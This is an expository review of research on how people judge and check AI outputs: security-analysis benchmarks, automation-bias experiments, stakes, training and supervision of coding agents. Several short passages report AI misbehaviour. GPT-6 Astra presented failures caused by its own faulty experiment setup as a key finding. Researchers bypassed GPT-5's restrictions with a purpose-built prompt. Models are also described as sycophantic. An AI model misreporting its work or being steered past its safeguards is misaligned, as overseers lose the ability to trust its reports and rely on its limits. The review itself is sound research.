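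Neither skill guarantees a useful picture of where a tool fails. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), who study AI that classifies skin lesions, criticise the common practice of measuring trust with overall ratings that are not tied to evidence of performance. A doctor may know that such a tool is right nine times in ten without knowing that most of its mistakes involve one type of mole. The doctor would then check every lesion equally, even if a few seconds' extra attention to that type would catch most of the errors.

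Users of language models usually see no score after each answer and often judge reliability by how the answer reads. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works by comparing the probability a model assigned to its answer with people's confidence after reading the answer and the model's explanation. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' probabilities did. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

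Both gaps narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to express more doubt where the model's probability was lower. Much of the information users need may therefore be in the model but missing from its confident prose. But rewording helps only to the extent that the model's probabilities are accurate, and in the tests by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, models were usually overconfident.

### What does a recent profile look like?

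*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* comes close to a published profile of where models fail at security work. Besides sorting alerts, the models investigated 25 attacks from training platforms for security analysts and answered 229 questions about them. Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly answered an average of about 82% of the questions per case and GPT-5 about 81%, but Claude got every question right in only eight of the 25 cases and GPT-5 in five. The table shows the share of questions each model got right about different parts of an attack, with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for comparison.

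| What the question concerned | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning a network for weaknesses | 92% | 100% | 90% |
| Getting into the network | 74% | 71% | 67% |
| Running malicious code | 65% | 81% | 81% |
| Hiding from defenders | 54% | 74% | 74% |
| Stealing passwords | 73% | 64% | 86% |
| Controlling infected machines remotely | 74% | 76% | 64% |
| Copying data out | 85% | 83% | 92% |

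Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have almost the same average score but different weak spots. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, an analyst should check answers about stolen passwords most carefully; with GPT-5, answers about remote control. However, most categories have between 11 and 39 questions, so a ten-point gap could easily be due to chance.

The models also tended to make opposite kinds of mistakes on alerts. Across the two datasets, Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised seven false alarms on 80 harmless alerts and GPT-5 raised none, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Claude missed one of 55 real attacks and GPT-5 missed three, but that difference could be due to chance. Claude caught all 50 attacks in one dataset, but by the rule of three its true miss rate there could still be as high as about 6%.

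A profile should also describe how a tool fails, because some failures are obvious and others are easy to overlook. GPT-4o failed on 45% of the questions. On more than half of those it gave up, so the user would have known that there was no answer, but on 19% of all questions it gave a confident wrong answer. GPT-5 failed on only 19% of the questions, but gave a confident wrong answer on 15%. Its overall failure rate was less than half of GPT-4o's, but its rate of confident wrong answers was only about a fifth lower.

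Both newer models failed most often because an early mistake spoiled the answers that depended on it. If the model fails to extract a malicious document from the network traffic, for example, nothing it reports about that document can be trusted. An analyst with little time should therefore check the first steps of an investigation before the conclusions.

Not every failure was repeatable. When the researchers ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times on each task with settings meant to keep the output constant, the models didn't always use the same commands, and one wrong command could change the result. GPT-4o's scores varied more on the harder tasks. Bansal and colleagues would call such errors inconsistent and therefore harder to learn. A user who sees a model handle a case correctly once can't assume it will do so again.

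The strongest models of late 2026 have different strengths and weaknesses, but a pattern Bromiley described still holds. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives models its own work and grades them by the standard it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October results, the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended tasks that need judgement. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

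While running a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra gave them too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who checked only the calculation and the clarity of the write-up could miss the mistake. Someone who knew of this weakness would first check whether the experiment had worked.

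*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models in November, none of which met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on the index Epoch compiles from benchmarks. The models tended to rely on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

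New users can learn where to begin from published profiles like these, but the profiles leave out whatever is specific to the user's workplace. No public benchmark could show, for example, that a model will mistake one company's backups for theft. A model's performance also depends on the set-up. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, GPT-5 answered 88% of the questions about network traffic when given them one at a time and 75% when given them all together.

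### What happens to a profile when the model changes?

In another 2019 paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues had participants learn where an AI failed and then gave them a more accurate version. When the new version misjudged objects that the old one had judged correctly, people kept accepting its verdicts, so the person and the AI could do worse together even though the AI had improved. The researchers then retrained real prediction models on more data, for tasks such as estimating credit risk, and found that ordinary training methods often introduced errors in cases the earlier model had gotten right.

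A language model can change while keeping the same name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%, about as good as guessing, while the cheaper GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. A user who had learned in March to choose GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 for this task would have been choosing the worse model by June.

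The security benchmark offers weaker but more recent evidence. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions about malicious code and hiding from defenders, the older model's two weakest areas. Its own weakest area was stolen passwords, where the older model had been average. In the hardest computer-memory case, the new model answered five of 15 questions and the old one eight. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5 had a separate problem: it stopped some investigations with policy-violation errors until the researchers used a prompt designed to get around its restrictions.

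Users often can't avoid such changes by keeping the old model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer available after October 2025, so the researchers couldn't test it on newer cases.

Some weaknesses persist after a model is updated. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on Epoch's index but trailed Fable 5.1 at software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall on 206 tasks from eleven fields but still called it bad at software engineering. Other weaknesses disappear quickly. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A user who still checked every such chart as carefully as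 they did a year earlier would be wasting time.

Users who aren't told about an update would struggle to detect a modest decline in a tool's reliability from experience. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses an experiment in which 60 people worked with an aid that sometimes became 5% or 10% less reliable without warning, over periods of up to 100 cases. Even a user who recorded every error would find the smaller decline hard to detect. Suppose an aid falls from 90% to 85% reliable, and this user becomes suspicious after 15 errors in 100 cases. The user would notice the decline only about 54% of the time, and would suspect an unchanged aid about 7% of the time. Users who check only some of the outputs have even less evidence to judge from.

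A faster way to learn where each new version fails is to keep a set of old cases with known answers and run the version on them. The set should include cases that the old version got right. Suppose a tool got 20 of 200 cases wrong, and an update leaves the error rate at 10% but spreads the errors randomly across the cases. A user who reruns only the 20 old failures will see about 18 of them come out right and think the new version is much better. Rerunning the other 180 would show that about 18 of them are now wrong.

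## Do people check more when errors cost more?

In surveys, many people say they check AI output more carefully when a mistake would do more harm. Experiments support this only in part. When researchers raise the cost of a wrong answer, people tend to take longer or rely on the tool a little less, but they often still miss its mistakes.

### Raising the cost of a mistake

The experiment that comes closest to testing the expected-loss rule is small and predates language models. Ezer, Fisk and Rogers (2008), in *Age-Related Differences in Reliance Behavior Attributable to Costs*, gave a counting task and an imperfect decision aid to 16 people aged 18 to 28 and 16 aged 65 to 74. They varied the cost of an error and the cost of verifying the aid's answer, and measured how often participants accepted the answer without counting for themselves. Participants accepted unverified answers less often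 as the cost of an error rose, as the rule recommends. The younger group adjusted more than the older one, and participants generally relied on the aid less than they should have.

Ezer and colleagues also report that participants relied on the aid more when verifying cost less. The rule predicts the opposite, because a check is worth doing more often when it costs less. The abstract doesn't explain this, so the wording may be a mistake.

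Time pressure also makes checking harder. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people relied more on a facial recognition system when they had less time. When the system was wrong, its advice reduced their accuracy by 44% under high time pressure and 31% under low. That difference could be due to chance, because the system made only two errors at each level of pressure. Most participants failed to overrule those errors however much time they had.

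Much larger experiments have tested whether money makes people more careful with a language model. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that a language model was likely to misstate, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

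In Studies 2 to 4, some of the 2,508 participants could see the AI's answers and others could not. Half of each group gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". The table shows each result first without money at stake, then with it.

| | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for AI advice, out of six | 5.44 → 4.93 | 5.27 → 4.53 | Advice appeared automatically |
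| Correct answers, with AI | 10% → 17% | 11% → 16% | 7% → 14% |
| Correct answers, without AI | 28% → 33% | 28% → 27% | 27% → 27% |
| "I don't know", with AI | 1% → 2% | 2% → 8% | 1% → 7% |
| "I don't know", without AI | 17% → 21% | 32% → 41% | 35% → 39% |

Financial incentives made people ask for advice less often and get more answers right. In Studies 3 and 4, only people with AI got more answers right, so the incentives probably led them to override bad advice. The studies didn't record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere, so participants may have checked the advice or just trusted their own memory.

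People with access to AI rarely said "I don't know", even though declining would have saved them money. In Study 3, people with both AI and money at stake answered 16% of the questions correctly, declined 8%, and got the other 76% wrong. Under the payment rule, they lost an average of 6 cents per question. People without AI lost about half a cent, mainly because they declined 41% of the questions.

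The participants' confidence helps explain why. In Study 2, people with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at an average of 74 out of 100, compared with 38 for people without AI. Someone with a 74% chance of being right would expect to gain nearly 5 cents by answering. These people knew what an error cost but badly underestimated how likely one was, much like the lawyers who thought ChatGPT couldn't invent cases.

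Raising both payments to $10 would give people more reason to look up the answer. But it wouldn't make "I don't know" a better choice for someone who couldn't look it up, because that depends on how large the loss is relative to the gain. The experiments also can't show how people behave with a tool that is usually right, because accepting that tool's answers would often be sensible.

### Why doesn't more effort catch more errors?

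People can work harder without learning anything new. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease from images of computer-generated creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right about 28 of the 40 images. In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild, and participants expected a £1.50 bonus that would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. In the raised-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening, and participants expected a £4.50 bonus that would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90%. Everyone received the full £4.50 in the end.

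Johnson tested four hypotheses about the raised-stakes group, and only one held:

- **They would be more accurate.** They weren't.
- **They would accept fewer of the AI's wrong diagnoses.** They accepted more, a small to medium effect (r = 0.27).
- **They would take longer.** They did, by 0.44 standard deviations when the AI was helping.
- **They would trust the AI less.** The median trust rating was 3.38 in both groups.

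In the low-stakes group, taking longer helped people stick to a correct first diagnosis when the AI contradicted it. One standard deviation of extra time roughly tripled the odds that they would. Johnson concludes that in the raised-stakes group, people who deliberated longer deferred more to the AI, even when it was wrong. But the two estimated effects cancel out almost exactly, which suggests only that extra time didn't help in that group.

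Participants' only other source was a tutorial on the symptoms, so they spent most of the extra time looking at the same image. In terms of the checking rule, they spent more time on each check without raising its catch rate.

The experiment is weak evidence that high stakes make over-reliance worse. The sample was small, and both groups gave the diagnoses a median importance of 5 out of 5, so the low-stakes group may also have thought a lot was at stake. The bonus depended on accuracy across the whole session, so the experiment can't show whether people would check a dangerous case more carefully than a trivial one.

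High stakes are a reason to gather more evidence, but they don't change which evidence is more reliable. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine flying a twin-engine airliner after a loud bang. The computer indicated a fire in engine 1, the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing, and the students had to choose which engine to shut down. The scenario had 18 versions, which varied how often the computer and the gauges were each right (50%, 80% or 90% of the time) and whether the nearest airport was close or far away.

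The students generally followed the more reliable source, and the distance to the airport made no difference. They were right to ignore the distance, because if the computer is right 80% of the time and the gauges 50%, following the computer is the better choice whether a mistake would delay the flight or crash it. More serious consequences should have made them want another instrument to check, but the scenario didn't include one.

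### Doubting, checking and relying

Few experiments observe checking directly. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes scepticism, which is recognising that an answer may need checking, from verification and reliance. For example, a traveller may doubt an airline chatbot's account of the refund policy and book anyway, or open the policy page and misread it. Researchers often treat the three as the same thing.

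All 18 studies in the review examined reliance, but only six examined verification and only two examined scepticism. If higher stakes don't reduce reliance, a study that measures only reliance can't show where people went wrong. They may not have doubted the answer, they may have doubted it without checking, or they may have checked and missed the error. These problems have different solutions. For example, a link to a source makes checking easier but may not help someone who has no doubts.

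The review found that links to sources tended to make people rely less on wrong answers, while explanations alone made them rely more on both right and wrong ones. In one trial, a warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. More specific descriptions of where an AI tends to fail looked more promising, though there is less evidence about them.

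None of the studies compared how people treat different kinds of content. Some, for example, used only medical questions. People say they check medical answers more carefully than restaurant tips, but these studies don't test whether they do.

### Holding people responsible

Employees often lose less from an error than their employer does, and making them answer for their decisions could narrow this gap. An experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) supports this idea. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, it found that holding people accountable for accuracy reduced over-reliance on an automated aid and the resulting *commission errors*, in which someone follows an aid's recommendation despite evidence against it.

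Simply telling people that they are responsible may do less. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* describes an experiment in which people chose job candidates with the help of AI. On the first task, people told they were responsible for the decision spent an average of 55 seconds on one detailed view of the information, compared with 48 in the control group. Times varied so much between individuals that this difference could easily be chance. A third group, whose instructions mentioned system errors, spent 74 seconds on the detailed view but only about half as long on the broader view as the control group did. The warning may have shifted their attention without increasing it.

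Adding a second person can also fail to improve checking. In another experiment in her NASA report, Skitka had 144 students run a simple flight simulator, either alone or in pairs. An automated aid gave six wrong instructions, and the instruments that contradicted it were always accurate. The students followed 3.25 of the six on average. Having a partner made no difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Telling students that they *must* verify didn't clearly help, but explaining the errors people tend to make did.

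The partner also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, so a second reviewer with nothing else to do might catch more errors. But reviewers in a SOC usually have other work too. When two people must approve a playbook, the second may check it less carefully because the first has already approved it.

### What happens after a long run of correct answers?

People's checking also changes with experience. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, most of the students received a diagnosis from an automated aid. They could verify it by opening the relevant instrument readings, usually two to four, before ordering a repair. The researchers told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should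 check its diagnoses.

As the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses over two hours, students opened fewer of the useful but nonessential readings. They kept opening about 93.5% of the readings needed to confirm the diagnosis. They were less thorough when checking took more work, completing about 98% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91% for the most complex.

Then the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 students using it followed the advice. Of the 14 students working without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to spot the mistake but spent no more time on each than usual, which the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing". The students who caught the error slowed down when the numbers didn't fit.

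A second experiment with 88 students tested this explanation. The researchers stopped the simulation right after the students accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asked what they had seen. Of the eleven students who had accepted it, six had skipped a necessary reading and five had opened all the necessary ones. Four of those five couldn't correctly recall what the readings showed, and three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low.

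A log of opened records can overstate how much someone has checked. If an analyst opens the list of VPN addresses behind every "harmless" verdict, the log will look the same whether or not the analyst looks for a match. Asking the analyst for the matching entry would be a better test, because they would have to read the list to find it.

In the second experiment, 2 of the 44 students who had seen the aid fail near the start accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. The students who had seen the early failure also opened more of the necessary readings (97% compared with 92%). Their trust partly recovered as the aid got more diagnoses right, but they kept checking almost everything.

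The number of correct diagnoses before the final failure made no clear difference to how many students followed the wrong advice. Six of 44 did after five correct diagnoses, and five of 44 did after 20. This doesn't support the idea that vigilance keeps falling with every success, but the sessions lasted at most two hours, and analysts may use the same tool for months without noticing a failure.

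### How do experienced users supervise coding agents?

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. Blockchain News reports that new users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by the time they had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

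The Decoder, reporting on the same study, stresses that experienced users don't intervene *much* more often. Both descriptions are fair, because the rate nearly doubled but Claude still completed more than nine in ten turns without interruption. Experienced users seem to rely less on approving each step in advance and more on watching the work and stepping in. That could save time without letting more errors through if they notice each problem before it does damage, which is easier with a badly designed function than with a command that deletes a database.

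The figures don't show whether experienced users catch more errors. People who complete 750 sessions may have been more confident from the start, and they may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that Claude Code required approval for every action by default, so some users may have preferred to work without approvals but only discovered with experience that they could turn them off.

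Anthropic has since made a more autonomous mode the default on several plans. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, it reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and suggests that reviewing them can become a habit. It also reports that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure tested. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer, but its concern about habit is plausible.

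The 97% approval rate alone doesn't show that people approve requests without reading them, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands that a careful reviewer would also approve. Users reject about 30 of every 1,000 requests. If ten of the 1,000 were dangerous, those 30 rejections could include all ten or none of them. To find out how often users catch dangerous commands, somebody would have to plant harmless imitations and count how many of them users rejected.

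Users may also copy their colleagues. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 people who could do each task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. In some runs, accepting answers unchecked became more attractive when a person's neighbours did it. With a poor AI and hard tasks, verification fell from 29% of choices without this influence to 0.2% at its strongest.

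Biswas then tried to reverse the decline, starting from a setting where simulated users chose to verify only 4% of the time. Cutting the cost of checking by three-quarters raised this to 12%. Making colleagues' checks visible raised it to nearly 100%, but only because Biswas assumed that users were strongly influenced by their colleagues' example. The model isn't fitted to data, so it shows only what would happen if people copied each other in this way. It also gives every task the same stakes, so it can't show whether people check higher-stakes work more.

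### When is less checking complacency?

Researchers call it *complacency* when people monitor an automated system too little because it seems reliable. In a 2000 article, *Attention and Complacency*, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that researchers can't call monitoring "too little" unless they know how much is right. A person watching several instruments can't look at all of them at once, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. To demonstrate complacency, researchers have to work out how often someone would look under ideal monitoring, which Moray and Inagaki called *eutactic*, and then show that people look less often.

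In Skitka's first experiment, for example, students on the flight simulator had to respond to 100 events while keeping the aircraft on course. The aid failed to announce six of the events and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid got only about 6 of these 12 right, while students without it got nearly all of them. On the other 88 events, however, students with the aid got about 83 right, compared with 72 for students without it.

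The aid therefore gained the students about 11 correct responses and lost them about 6. If all errors do equal harm, the students were better off with the aid, even though they missed so many of its failures. They were worse off if an error on one of those 12 events does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as any other error. An ideal observer might have used the aid and still caught more of its mistakes. But the missed events alone don't prove that the students were complacent, because they also had other work to attend to.

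Manzey and colleagues addressed the objection by working out which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis. By this standard, students who stopped opening unnecessary readings had become more efficient. But the standard doesn't establish whether a complete check is worth doing. If a wrong repair did little harm, it could be reasonable to skip even a necessary reading after the aid had been right 18 times in a row.

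The objection doesn't excuse students who opened the readings but didn't take them in. They spent time on a check that could hardly catch anything. However likely or serious an error was, they would have done better to read the numbers or skip the check. They may have opened the readings mainly because the researchers had told them to, just as an analyst might open a record only because the procedure requires it.

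Whether it makes sense to check less also depends on what the tool is used for. Suppose a team uses an AI to triage adware alerts. As in the earlier worked example, 2% of its "harmless" verdicts are wrong and each error costs $500. A new version makes a tenth as many errors, so the team also uses it for server alerts, where an error costs $50,000. The expected loss from an unchecked "harmless" verdict on a server alert is $100, compared with $10 for an adware alert under the old version. The table uses the same two checks as before: a quick one that costs $2 and catches half of all errors, and a full one that costs $30 and catches 95%.

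| Situation | p | L | No check | Quick check | Full check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, adware alerts | 2% | $500 | $10 | $7 | $30.50 | Quick check |
| New version, adware alerts | 0.2% | $500 | $1 | $2.50 | $30.05 | No check |
| New version, server alerts | 0.2% | $50,000 | $100 | $52 | $35 | Full check |

An analyst who stops checking adware alerts after the update is making the right choice and, by Moray and Inagaki's objection, should not be called complacent. An analyst who also stops checking server alerts is over-relying on the tool, which costs an average of $100 per alert instead of $35. Both analysts responded to the same improvement by checking less, so an observer can't tell which one is over-relying without knowing what the alerts are about.

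The second analyst's mistake is easy to make because users learn more from experience about p than about L. After the update, the tool makes an error about once in 500 verdicts instead of once in 50, so it seems safer every week.

Coding agents may create the same problem. The Decoder mentions growing trust and more ambitious tasks among the likely reasons people let Claude work alone for longer. A developer who stopped reading Claude's changes when it was writing throwaway scripts may still not read them when it starts editing the payment system. The developer should reconsider how much to check whenever the agent gets a new kind of work or a new permission, because a long run of good scripts doesn't show how much harm a mistake in the payment system would do.

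## What can formal training teach?

A few minutes of training can make people warier of AI. Teaching them which outputs to doubt takes longer and works less often, but they need that knowledge to match their checking to the cost of error.

Suppose an analyst receives 100 "harmless" verdicts from an AI tool, 10 of them wrong, and fully investigates 20 at random. On average, the analyst will find two of the errors. After a lesson on the general dangers of AI, the analyst might investigate 40 at random and find four. After a lesson on where this particular tool fails, the analyst might still investigate only 20 but select ones that include eight of the errors. A researcher who counted only the number of checks would rate the general lesson higher, even though the analyst found twice as many errors after the specific one.

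Trainers can tell people that a tool makes mistakes, describe where it makes them, let people experience its failures, or have people practise judging probabilities and score the results. Experiments have tested all four, though seldom with security analysts.

### Telling people that a tool makes mistakes

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian high-school students to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, which took about four minutes to read. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

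Students who had read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 56% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. But they also rejected 37% of the right suggestions, compared with 19%. Overall, they decided correctly whether to use a suggestion 57% of the time, and the others 62.5%. The text seems to have made them more suspicious without helping them tell good advice from bad. When students in either group rejected a wrong suggestion, they went on to choose the correct answer to the puzzle in only 22 of 69 cases.

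Urging people to be sceptical had a similar effect in an experiment by Peters and Scharlau. Participants classified geometric shapes with advice from an AI that got worse during the session. According to TRR 318, the German research centre behind the study, urging scepticism didn't improve their performance and tended to worsen it. Blanchard and colleagues describe another experiment in which interventions made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by the specific false claims it made.

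Puppart and Aru cite two studies with more encouraging results. In a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text reduced both the acceptance of wrong advice and the rejection of right advice. In a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, a short warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance, perhaps because it told people where to expect errors. Puppart and Aru's own study had only 36 students, so it could have missed a real benefit. Its results are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall in the acceptance of wrong suggestions to a 13-point rise.

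A longer lesson did better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop in which French pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models work and fail, and practised writing prompts and judging answers. Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 others solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

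Pupils from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time after using one of these incomplete prompts, compared with 28% for the others. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and scored slightly higher on the problems (11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3). However, they were not clearly better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones, because they accepted fewer incomplete prompts but also slightly fewer complete ones. The workshop's clearest effect was to make pupils question the chatbot more, with some evidence that it also improved their judgement.

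The researchers assigned whole classes to the two groups by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. A follow-up question is also a weak check, because the same chatbot answers it. The workshop did not cover looking facts up elsewhere.

A brief lesson seems to have made people pay more attention to the stakes. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, tested a short animation and a set of images on Australian adults without a university education. Either lesson made people less willing to ask ChatGPT high-risk health questions but didn't change their willingness to ask low-risk ones. This is close to following the expected-loss rule, but the researchers measured people's intentions, not their behavior.

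Training people to use an AI tool can make their work less accurate. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem on which GPT-4 tended to mislead them. About 84% of the consultants working without AI got it right, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who were also trained to prompt it. The training didn't help them avoid mistakes, and it may have made them trust the model more.

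Knowing more about AI doesn't necessarily make people better judges of their own work with it. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which ChatGPT users generally overestimated how well they had done, and those who knew most about AI overestimated the most. This is a correlation, and it may arise because confident people are more likely to learn about AI.

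### Describing where a tool goes wrong

A useful description of a tool's failures has to cover many of its errors without flagging too many correct answers. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, measure these two qualities for any group of cases, such as questions on one topic:

coverage = errors in the group ÷ all the tool's errors

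error ratio = errors in the group ÷ correct answers in the group

Suppose a tool makes 40 errors in 1,000 verdicts, and 24 of them are among the 60 verdicts about logins from abroad. The group's coverage is 60% and its error ratio is 24/36, or about 0.67. An analyst who learned only that errors are concentrated in this group could find 60% of them by investigating 6% of the verdicts.

Stringham and colleagues looked for such groups in a collection of school maths problems, sorted by the skill each one required. They counted a skill as worth teaching if the model got at least a third of its problems wrong (an error ratio of 0.5 or more). GPT-3.5 had five such skills, covering 38% of its errors, while the more capable GPT-4o had one, covering 11%. A better model may leave less to teach because its remaining errors are more scattered. Where mistakes have serious consequences, though, a group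 with a much lower error ratio may still be worth knowing about.

Some AI failures depend on what the user does. Language models tend towards *sycophancy*, agreeing with users even when the users are wrong. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Those who started with worse rankings got worse advice. After people were trained to write prompts with sycophancy in mind, the assistant copied their mistakes less often but still did so sometimes. Someone who knows about this weakness can ask for the model's answer before revealing their own.

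#### Notes beside each case

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested descriptions that people didn't have to remember. They asked 225 online workers to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some had a simulated AI to help, and some had both the AI and a note that appeared whenever a case belonged to a group the AI often got wrong. A note might say that the AI was right about only 20% of such cases.

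On the review and bird tasks, people who had the AI and the notes did better than people working alone. But people with the notes were not clearly more accurate overall, on any of the three tasks, than people who had only the AI. Blanchard and colleagues write in their review that the notes improved error-checking and appropriate reliance in all three areas, which is more than these results support.

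The notes worked best on two similar kinds of woodpecker. People who had only the AI tended to follow its mistakes, while people who saw the notes identified the birds themselves. The notes made no clear difference on the hotel reviews they flagged. The AI misjudged 80% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks, so anyone who reversed its verdict on those reviews would have been right that often. Most people evidently didn't do this, and they were poor at spotting fake reviews themselves.

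The notes also seem to have made people rely more on the AI in cases without a note, where it was right 95% of the time. A good failure profile can save effort in the same way, by showing users what they can safely leave unchecked.

#### Lessons learned in advance

At work, users often have to recognise a risky case themselves. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), Mozannar and colleagues used nine worked examples to teach people to do this. Participants answered questions about passages from Wikipedia and could hand any question to a simulated AI, which was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. During the lessons, they learned whether the AI had been right, compared similar examples, and wrote down a rule for when to use it.

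Only 25 of the 50 participants wrote the right rules, for example that the AI was good at questions about a particular topic. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. Those who wrote the right rules later scored about 63 out of 100, compared with 54 for the rest, though they may simply have been more attentive. Even they didn't always follow their own rules, which stayed on the screen throughout the test.

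Mozannar and colleagues (2023) tested a larger training programme in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. They used software to find and describe the cases where people relied on an AI too much or too little, then taught these patterns through practice with feedback and repeated the lessons that participants got wrong. One task was to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs, and the other was to answer multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. The table shows how often the final answers were right.

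| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, with on-screen advice on when to use it | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI, after lessons and with on-screen advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons clearly helped with the traffic lights but not with the exam questions. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations often showed when its answers were uncertain, so participants already had a clue about when to doubt them. The AI was also much better at the exam questions than the participants were, so someone who correctly doubted an answer might not have known a better one.

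For this reason, Stringham and colleagues repeated the exam task but asked participants only whether they would use the AI for each question. They tested 20 people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, before and after teaching them where the model was strong and weak. Eighteen got better at predicting its failures, and the average improvement was large. However, the study had no untrained comparison group, and participants saw the same 20 questions both times, so some of the improvement may have come from repetition.

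The lessons also made people worse at predicting failures on some subjects. Accuracy fell from 50% to 8% for machine learning and from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios, although it rose from 60% to 92% for elementary maths. Participants seem to have applied descriptions to the wrong questions. Flaws in the descriptions may also have contributed, because the software that Mozannar and colleagues used to write them recovered known weaknesses only moderately well when the researchers tested it.

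Predicting an error is more useful in security than in an exam. An analyst who suspects that a verdict is wrong but can't judge the alert can still look up a record or ask a colleague.

### Letting people experience failures

The traffic-light lessons combined descriptions with experience of the AI's mistakes. In a simpler version, participants practised and learned whether the AI had been right, but didn't get the descriptions. They scored 80.4%, which was not clearly different from the scores of participants who had the full lessons or no lessons, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from experience.

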